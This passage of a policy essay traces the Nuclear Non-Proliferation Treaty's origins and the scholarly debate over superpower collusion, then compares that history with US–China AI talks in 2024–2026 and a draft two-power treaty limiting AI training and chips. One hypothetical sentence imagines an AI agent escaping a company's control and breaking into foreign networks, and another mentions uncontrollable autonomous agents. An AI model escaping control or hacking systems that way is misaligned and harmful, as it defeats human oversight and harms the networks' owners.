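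Many governments also asked for a binding promise that nuclear states would not attack or threaten members without nuclear weapons, but the treaty contains none. Instead, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored a Security Council resolution in June 1968 that offered help to a non-nuclear member under nuclear attack or threat. The help would come through the Council, where each of the three had a veto.

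Inspection was unequal too, because the treaty requires it only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain tried to soften this by offering to open their civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, but the offer was voluntary and left out military sites. Each nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can also veto any amendment.

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, while France, India, Brazil and Argentina were among those that abstained. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July in London, Moscow and Washington. It would take effect once Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it, so neither France nor China could delay it.

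Seven weeks later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate put off its vote until 1969, but the treaty came into force in March 1970. The superpowers' disagreement over NATO had prevented a treaty for years, but once they had agreed on a text, the invasion only delayed it.

### Why two rivals colluded

The NPT is commonly explained as either a cartel, in which the superpowers forced unequal rules on everyone else, or a grand bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined the two explanations using a game-theoretic model, which works out what each state would choose given what it expects the others to do.

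They argue that until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons, because a stronger ally could help against the other side. France and China changed this view. France became a more difficult member of NATO once it had its own weapons, and China's nuclear progress coincided with its break with Moscow. Each superpower came to think that an ally with the bomb would be harder to control, and that restraining its own allies was therefore worth some sacrifice.

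Neither superpower wanted to act alone. If the United States stopped West Germany from getting nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union armed its own allies, it would anger an ally and leave the Soviet camp stronger. A state under pressure from one superpower might also turn to the other for protection. Each therefore needed to know that the other would accept the same restraint and not exploit the resulting quarrels. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made certain other states bear the burden.

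Coercing many states is difficult even for two superpowers acting together. Suppose that thirty states were able to build nuclear weapons. Threatening all thirty with sanctions or the loss of protection would strain both alliances at once, but if twenty-five complied willingly, the superpowers would have only five to coerce. Many states were willing because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one in which they and all their neighbours had the bomb. Their restraint was safe only if somebody stopped the neighbours, so the prospect of coercion against the few holdouts made it safer for the others to comply.

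Coe and Vaynman tested the theory with historical documents and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or failed to comply with it. If the superpowers were colluding, they should have pressured these states, or at least denied them help, even when protecting one might have won its support. Coe and Vaynman report that the data support this prediction. They also conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. That conclusion is less certain than the finding about superpower behaviour because it also depends on the model's account of what states would have done without the treaty.

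### Objections to the theory

Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) collects responses from four scholars. Hal Brands and Julia Macdonald found the theory largely convincing. The Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti, who had the most objections, thinks it gives too much weight to trouble inside the alliances. In his view, the main cause was the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which left American cities open to attack and made sharing nuclear weapons with allies much riskier. Both superpowers then wanted to stabilise Europe, which led to the treaty.

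Nuti also argues, with good evidence, that Moscow's main worry was always Germany, not China. He cites research by the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the UN had said "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that a bomb in India or Pakistan would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. By then West Germany had committed itself to the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

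This suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union had different motives, and that Moscow cared much less about a general rule than the theory implies. Collusion was still necessary, because the Soviet Union needed American help to restrain West Germany.

The United States also made exceptions. According to *Friendly Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS, Washington tacitly accepted Israel's nuclear weapons as long as Israel did not declare them. It later made an exception for Pakistan because of the war in Afghanistan. Brands quotes President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, telling the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Joint enforcement seems to have worked best when neither superpower urgently needed the state in question.

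Nuti also found a factual mistake in the data. Coe and Vaynman list Italy as an early supporter that needed only some diplomatic attention. He writes that Italy fought the treaty with an intensity that surprised the Americans and gave up only in 1975. The mistake concerns an important part of the theory, because enforcement is harder when fewer states comply willingly, though one wrong entry doesn't overturn the results. He also disputes the claim that neither superpower interfered in the other's alliance, since the United States used the prospect of nuclear technology to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow.

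In the model, only superpowers can stop a determined state from getting nuclear weapons, but Nuti points out that Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, asks how the model fits with earlier superpower cooperation, such as the creation of the agency in the 1950s and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Macdonald doubts that a theory about a world with two superpowers can show whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

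### Resentment and near-universal membership

West Germans complained even before they saw the joint draft. In February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger spoke of nuclear complicity between the superpowers, and his finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, compared the treaty to a new Versailles. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but the NPT would extend that promise to the Soviet Union and rule out a European nuclear force that included Germany. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, after Willy Brandt had become chancellor, and completed ratification in 1975, as Italy did.

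Both governments had won changes on inspection and duration, which made the treaty easier to accept but left its two classes of state unequal. France had been in a similar position in 1921, when it protected its smaller warships but could not change its battleship limit.

India belonged to neither alliance, so it had more freedom to refuse the treaty, and it has never joined. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so it recognised China's weapons and would have permanently barred India's. Indian diplomats called this discrimination and argued that the treaty should also stop existing arsenals from growing.

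France and China qualified as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty but did not join until 1992. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member, while China denounced the treaty as a superpower plot. Their absence did not stop other states from joining, but it left two of the five recognised nuclear powers with no legal duty to withhold weapons from others, or to negotiate on disarmament, for more than twenty years.

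The complaint about disarmament grew after the Cold War. When the treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely in return for a stronger review process and new political commitments on disarmament and the Middle East. Non-nuclear states gave up the leverage the fixed term had given them, and many later concluded that the nuclear states had not kept their side of the agreement. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

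Potter and Bidgood (2018), in *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, noted that strong dislike of this new treaty was one of the few things on which American and Russian diplomats still agreed. It is less clear that broken promises on disarmament lead other countries to seek the bomb. Adam Scheinman, an American non-proliferation specialist, calls the evidence linking disarmament steps to particular non-proliferation results "thin" in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (2021), but notes that governments base policy on assumptions about the link anyway. A state may think the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair and still prefer it to having nuclear-armed neighbours.

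Despite this resentment, almost every country is a member of the treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the total as 191, while Gibbons counts all but five of the world's states. The difference probably comes from North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only four have them today besides the five the treaty recognises.

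Membership suggests that a state thought staying out would be worse, but it is a poor measure of approval, because some states joined under pressure or in return for separate favours. The other members' compliance protected a country's security, and a country that refused to join could lose civilian nuclear trade or the goodwill of a superpower.

### A joint draft that failed

In 1979 the superpowers tried again, this time on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. According to *New types and systems of WMD* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the subject came out of a Soviet proposal for a general ban on new weapons of mass destruction, and in 1977 the Soviet Union listed radiological weapons among its examples. Western states objected to banning unspecified future weapons but were willing to consider particular ones.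 The Soviet Union and the United States held bilateral talks alongside the multilateral ones.

In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union gave the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva what its record describes as a joint proposal on the "major elements" of a treaty banning the development, production, stockpiling and use of radiological weapons. The two governments had worked well together despite a public dispute over American plans for the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. Kucharski, Bidgood and Warnke argue in *Negotiating draft Radiological Weapons Convention* that both had a reason to settle their differences over the treaty's scope, because success might help more ambitious arms control talks. The effort continued until 1992 but never produced a treaty.

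The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, attributes the failure partly to disputes over scope and definitions. Sweden wanted the treaty to ban attacks on nuclear power stations, which could spread far more radioactive material than any purpose-built weapon. Some non-aligned states feared that a definition excluding nuclear explosives would seem to legitimize nuclear weapons. Other members thought the narrow ban the superpowers had agreed on left out the more serious dangers.

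The rules in Geneva had also changed. Until 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union chaired the disarmament committee together, and in 1968 they were able to take the NPT to the General Assembly, where a majority could endorse it over objections. The committee's successor rotated its chair and worked by consensus, so any member could block a text.

The stakes were also lower, because no country was known to have radiological weapons in service. Other governments had little to fear from delay, and the superpowers had little reason to make concessions or threaten anyone. Both had cared enough about the NPT to spend months pressing their allies.

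### Superpower cooperation in 2026

For decades American and Soviet diplomats protected their work on non-proliferation from their countries' other disputes. Potter and Bidgood call that work "largely immune to the political storms" of the Cold War, but found in 2018 that it no longer was. At an NPT meeting that spring, the Russian and American delegations traded accusations about chemical attacks, arms control violations and NATO nuclear sharing, an issue their predecessors had settled in 1966.

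New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. A month earlier, in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) had urged Washington to begin three-way talks with Russia and China and to accept a Russian offer to extend the treaty's limits for a year.

The NPT's members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 for their five-yearly review and failed to agree on a final document. It was the third failure in a row, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its forces had occupied.

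This time the main dispute was between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the Americans insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told delegates that his goal had been "to make everyone equally unhappy", but he never put the text to a decision.

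The nuclear powers also argued among themselves. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020 and proposed arms control talks among several powers. China's disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, dismissed the proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibility onto others. Russia and China criticised Washington for letting New START lapse without a successor.

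Yet the five recognised nuclear states cooperated on one matter, which Flatoff and Kimball describe as the removal of specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations, the text lost its references to the urgency of disarmament, to a successor to New START, and to the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the lack of progress on both the five states' resistance and the war with Iran.

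Most other members support the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, and they defeated an American attempt to delete the passage endorsing it. But they could not get a commitment to resume arms control negotiations. Ireland, which had started the campaign for the NPT almost seventy years earlier, issued a statement with Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa saying they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear states.

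The failure left the treaty's legal obligations in place. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned the nuclear states not to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear states did not keep theirs. The next review conference is due in 2031.

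## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They had also endorsed, in general terms, human control of the technology. They had announced no limits on the systems either country may build, no way to check on each other, and no role for other states. The most ambitious claim, that the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, comes from a television interview with the American treasury secretary.

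### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that each government then published its own summary. They issued no joint statement and announced no joint projects or rules.

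The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially on chips.

The choice of officials suggests that the two governments had different aims. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included specialists in AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with technical agencies only in a supporting role. Geopolitechs concludes that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

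The United States and China also disagreed about global rules. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, with standards based on broad consensus rather than the wishes of a small group of countries. The United States did not endorse this and avoided words such as "rules" and "standards". So in 2024 China publicly opposed the method that had produced the NPT, in which two powers wrote the central terms and then showed them to everyone else.

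When Biden and Xi met for the last time, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI order a nuclear strike. The principle was probably easy to accept, since few leaders would want to give that decision to a machine. But the sentence did not define human control or give either country a way to verify that the other was complying. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

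### The Beijing summit of May 2026

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his government showed little interest in resuming the AI talks and concentrated on chip exports. He visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the main meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers trade, Taiwan and Ukraine but does not mention AI.

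Five days after that meeting, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had discussed AI and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He gave no date or agenda. The American government had made no similar announcement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

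Trump had already told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

Bessent's aim resembles that of the superpowers when they cooperated on the NPT, but the NPT restrained governments, and he was talking about criminals, terrorists or other private groups.

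At the Beijing summit, the two governments also adopted the same phrase but meant different things by it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and China used the phrase too. According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Beijing's meaning included respect for China's "core interests" and competition within "proper limits", while Washington mainly wanted competition to be manageable enough to bring economic and political benefits.

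### The SI Dialogue and the incident channel

Reuters reported on 21 July that Bessent would lead the American side in AI talks with China, and Trump confirmed it two days later, according to Asia Times (2026). The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the session was part of the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry later said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, would set up the dialogue (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

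Responsibility for the AI talks had thus moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to trade negotiators. This gives the talks more senior leadership but may expose them to quarrels over tariffs. The trade truce between the two countries lasts only until 10 January 2027.

Xi and Trump met in the Oval Office on 24 September. According to the Chinese readout quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026), Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and keep it under human control. According to the same readout, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

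Hours before the meeting, Trump had written something very different on social media. He said that "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. The White House had not published a readout by the following morning, so the Chinese account was the only official record of what Trump said in the meeting.

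The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China published its own list of eight points of consensus the next day. The table compares the American and Chinese wording. The American wording is as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and a foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

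| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
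| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The American and Chinese versions differ only in what they call the technology. The White House claimed agreement on "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China neither confirmed nor denied this, and its officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". The difference is minor, but the two governments could not agree on one text, even for a few lines about talks. If they ever negotiate a limit, they will need a shared definition of what it covers, as the naval powers did when they defined a capital ship by its tonnage and guns.

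China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a broader understanding, saying at a briefing that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). He did not say what either government would do to prevent them.

The incident channel is the most practical of the September agreements. Some commentators compared it to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other. The two countries also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

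Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, later described what people close to the Chinese negotiators wanted to settle next, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. The first proposal was a common scale of AI risks, including a definition of a serious loss of control. Another was a set of rules for which incidents a government had to report, how quickly it had to report them and what information it had to share. The account also called for China to take full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a voice. The American government had not published an agenda.

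According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent had mentioned possible subjects including autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

### Did China change its position on global rules?

Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a foreign journalist asked Guo on 28 September whether China was changing its approach and whether the new arrangement could serve as a framework for governing AI worldwide. The journalist said China had long favoured broad multilateral cooperation, while the arrangement looked more like the narrow American idea of safety talks and warnings. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel, and also called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone.

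Wang went further on 23 October, when he met two American visitors, the Asia Society's John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman. He said China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). No other official statement from either side comes closer to proposing a two-power core, because the two countries would discuss rules meant to apply to everyone. But Wang spoke only of discussing rules, not writing them, and did not say whether other governments would join before or after the two had agreed. His remark is still compatible with a central role for the UN if the two countries took their ideas there, but it is harder to reconcile with Trump's promise a month earlier to reject any global mechanism.

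### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks in New York on 10 November, a week before he left for the next summit. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the SI Dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

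He added that he expected the two sides to share their best methods of testing advanced models before companies release them, as well as ways to keep the technology subject to human judgment. He said the two governments had already agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

An exchange of testing practices could matter a good deal, because if American and Chinese testers used similar methods, each government could more easily understand the other's warnings about a dangerous model. But Bessent only expected the exchange, and sharing a method does not oblige anyone to use it, publish the results or hold back a model that fails. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

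### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting at a tense time. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

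The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI. Reuters reported the interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in at least two ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

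The first version covers every military decision involving AI, down to the choice of a single target. The second covers only the launch of a major operation, after which machines might select and attack targets on their own. Bessent did not explain whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation once, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

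The Chinese readout is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presented this as his own proposal, not as something Trump had accepted. Xi did not mention weapons or military decisions.

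The two accounts are compatible, because human control of AI could include human control of its military uses. But Bessent's claim has little other support. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent also had a reason to play it up, since he presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

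If he was right, the Shenzhen understanding is much wider than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be much harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. A person would still be involved, as the agreement requires, but would have little real control.

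In Shenzhen Trump also repeated his opposition to international rules. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good", though he conceded that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control. The two leaders did differ on global rules, but in Shenzhen Xi did not propose a limit on either country's AI systems.

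It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue held its November round. Bessent and the Chinese readout described a meeting between the presidents, not a separate session on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs and the trade truce still to settle. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had emptied the G20's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for that meeting.

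### Talk, notification, principle or limit?

The table sorts the items agreed or announced between 2024 and November 2026 into four types. Governments that agree to talks commit only to meet. Under a notification duty, they commit to pass on information. A declared principle is a standard of conduct that they accept without any means of enforcing it. A binding limit restricts what they may build or do.

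| Item | Kind | Who announced it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Talk | Both governments, separately | Any joint result |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Declared principle | The White House | What counts as control |
| Government dialogue, May 2026 | Talk | China's foreign ministry | Date and agenda |
| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | Talk | Both governments, separately | Agenda |
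| Incident channel, September 2026 | Notification | Both governments, separately | Which incidents, how soon and in what detail |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Talk, still only expected | Bessent | Whether China has agreed |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Declared principle | Bessent | Which decisions, and how much human involvement |

None of these agreements sets a binding limit. They specify no quantities, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model, and don't provide for inspectors or other verification. They also give other states no role, although Chinese officials say they want the UN to have one. The strictest limits on AI between the two countries are the American chip restrictions, which China opposes. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence.

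Among the Washington agreements, the SI Dialogue most resembles the Four-Power Treaty, whose members promised to consult one another but not to act. Even that treaty, however, was a single signed text that all four governments ratified. The incident channel has a precedent in the Five-Power Treaty, which required each navy to give the others specific details of its new ships, including their displacement and main dimensions. These reports could help members judge whether the others were keeping to the tonnage limits. The AI channel has no list of what to report yet, and there are no agreed limits that its reports could help check.

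On the first of the three tests, the United States and China have started talks with each other before involving anyone else, but they have not settled any terms that others could accept or refuse.

### A first step or a substitute?

Analysts who welcomed the September summit told CBS News that it mattered because it created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Fudan University (2026) had already called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising after the Beijing summit. The best argument for this view is Yuyuan Tantian's, that two governments cannot coordinate their response to a major risk if they disagree about what one is, so they have to start with definitions and incident reports. A record of past incidents would also help both governments see how the risks develop.

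The channel could be useful even if it never led to a treaty. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American company's control and broke into Chinese computer networks. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a quick, credible warning through the channel could prevent retaliation.

The lack of limits after six months is not very surprising either. The United States and the Soviet Union took more than four years to get from their first talks on the NPT to agreement on its central ban.

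The opposite view is that the talks let both governments appear responsible while avoiding limits, and the history since 2024 gives it some support. The Geneva talks led to little, and two years later the two countries announced a new dialogue under different officials. Trump has also said that he doesn't want new restrictions. By contrast, the American and Soviet governments of the 1960s both wanted a treaty, though their negotiators disagreed about its terms.

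Bessent's reasoning makes limits still less likely. In his CNBC interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, a cap on the most advanced American systems would make the United States less safe, even if China accepted the same cap. China has used the talks to object to chip restrictions, and it may value the talks partly as a way to get those restrictions eased.

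The sceptical view explains American behaviour better so far. But calling the talks a substitute for limits implies that limits were available, and neither government had offered any. Several researchers outside government have proposed a binding agreement, but neither Washington nor Beijing was ready to sign one. The reporting rules that Yuyuan Tantian described would be a more modest test of whether the two governments want more than talks. If they agreed on which incidents to report and how quickly, each would have a specific duty, and the other might notice if that duty was not met.

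## Could a US–China agreement on AI be extended to other states?

An agreement between the United States and China could probably slow the development of frontier AI for a few years, but it would need the cooperation of other states almost at once. Companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply most of the products that a limit on AI chips would have to cover, and developers elsewhere could catch up while American and Chinese developers held back. The most detailed proposal, a draft treaty from 2025, would put Washington and Beijing in charge of the rules and penalise states that stayed out. Neither government has adopted it, and so far the two have agreed only to talk and to warn each other of incidents.

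### The smallest group that gains

Restraint in a dangerous technology benefits every state, including those that show none, so each has a reason to leave restraint to others. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling used the letter k for the smallest number of participants who would gain by cooperating even if everyone else refused. If the United States and China formed such a group, known as a k-group, they could start cooperating on their own and recruit others later.

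The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every state gains 100 units if all of the world's frontier AI capacity is under restraint, and proportionally less if only part of it is. Two leading states have 50 and 35 per cent of that capacity, a third state has 5 per cent, and minor developers share the rest. Under restraint, each leader loses 60 units in income and power, and the third state loses 10.

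| Who shows restraint | Capacity restrained | First leader | Second leader | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First leader only | 50% | −10 | 50 | 50 |
| Both leaders | 85% | 25 | 25 | 85 |
| Both leaders and the third state | 90% | 30 | 30 | 80 |

A leader that stops alone gains 50 and loses 60, for a net loss of 10. If both leaders stop, each gains 85 and loses 60, for a net gain of 25. The two leaders are therefore a k-group.

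Their agreement would still be fragile, because each leader could gain by cheating. If only the second leader secretly resumed work, it would get 50 units instead of 25. If only the first did, it would get 35 instead of 25. But if one leader's cheating led the other to abandon the agreement too, both would end with nothing. Each leader therefore needs a way to check on the other.

The third state already gets 85 units without doing anything. By joining, it would gain another 5 but give up 10, so it needs a side payment or a threat worth at least 5. The leaders can fund the payment because the third state's entry gives them 5 each. If each paid 2.5, the third state would break even and each leader would still be 2.5 better off.

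Very small developers would be harder to bring in. A state with 1 per cent of capacity and the same cost of 10 would need 9 units of compensation to join, but each leader would gain only 1 from its entry, so the leaders would have to threaten it or go ahead without it.

The shares would not stay fixed either, because other developers could keep building while the leaders did not. In this example, the leaders stop gaining from restraint once their combined share falls to 60 per cent. The example also assumes that danger falls in proportion to the capacity restrained. If one system built anywhere could cause a catastrophe, restraining 85 per cent of capacity would mainly delay it.

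### The case for starting with two

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, for starting with the United States and China. They wrote that only these two countries had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models, which gave them a short time to set limits. They wanted the two presidents to talk first and a wider international order to follow.

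Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that an agreement is easier to reach when it needs fewer states. During the Cold War only two superpowers had to agree, and even in treaties with many members they could lead and make it easier for others to follow. This history gives some support to starting with a US–China agreement and extending it to other states. But Lamberth and Scharre doubt that AI fits the pattern, because it is more like electricity than a submarine, and a technology that spreads so widely needs many more governments to take part.

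### A draft treaty with two governments in charge

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the two-power idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, and fear that AI much smarter than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. Their treaty would bar governments and companies from building such AI until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

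Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On their view, the two countries are a k-group only briefly and must use that time to bring in everyone else.

An Executive Council would run the coalition of member states. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Council. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body. Every Council decision would need both governments' agreement, and either could veto the technical body's proposals. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

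The Council could admit other states with great power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of members to negotiation. They expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, to join the agreement only if it suits their interests. But every new Council member would have a veto, and they want few vetoes so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The Council could also let selected states join its debates without a vote.

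Ordinary members would have almost no power over the terms. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council's own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. On the second test, this agreement would have a stronger two-power core than the NPT, whose other members had real influence over everything but the central ban. If Washington and Beijing quarrelled, the rules could not be amended, but the existing limits would stay in force until a state withdrew.

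Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They think governments could take some steps at once, including setting up a hotline between American and Chinese officials. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is similar.

### Limits on training and chips

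The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

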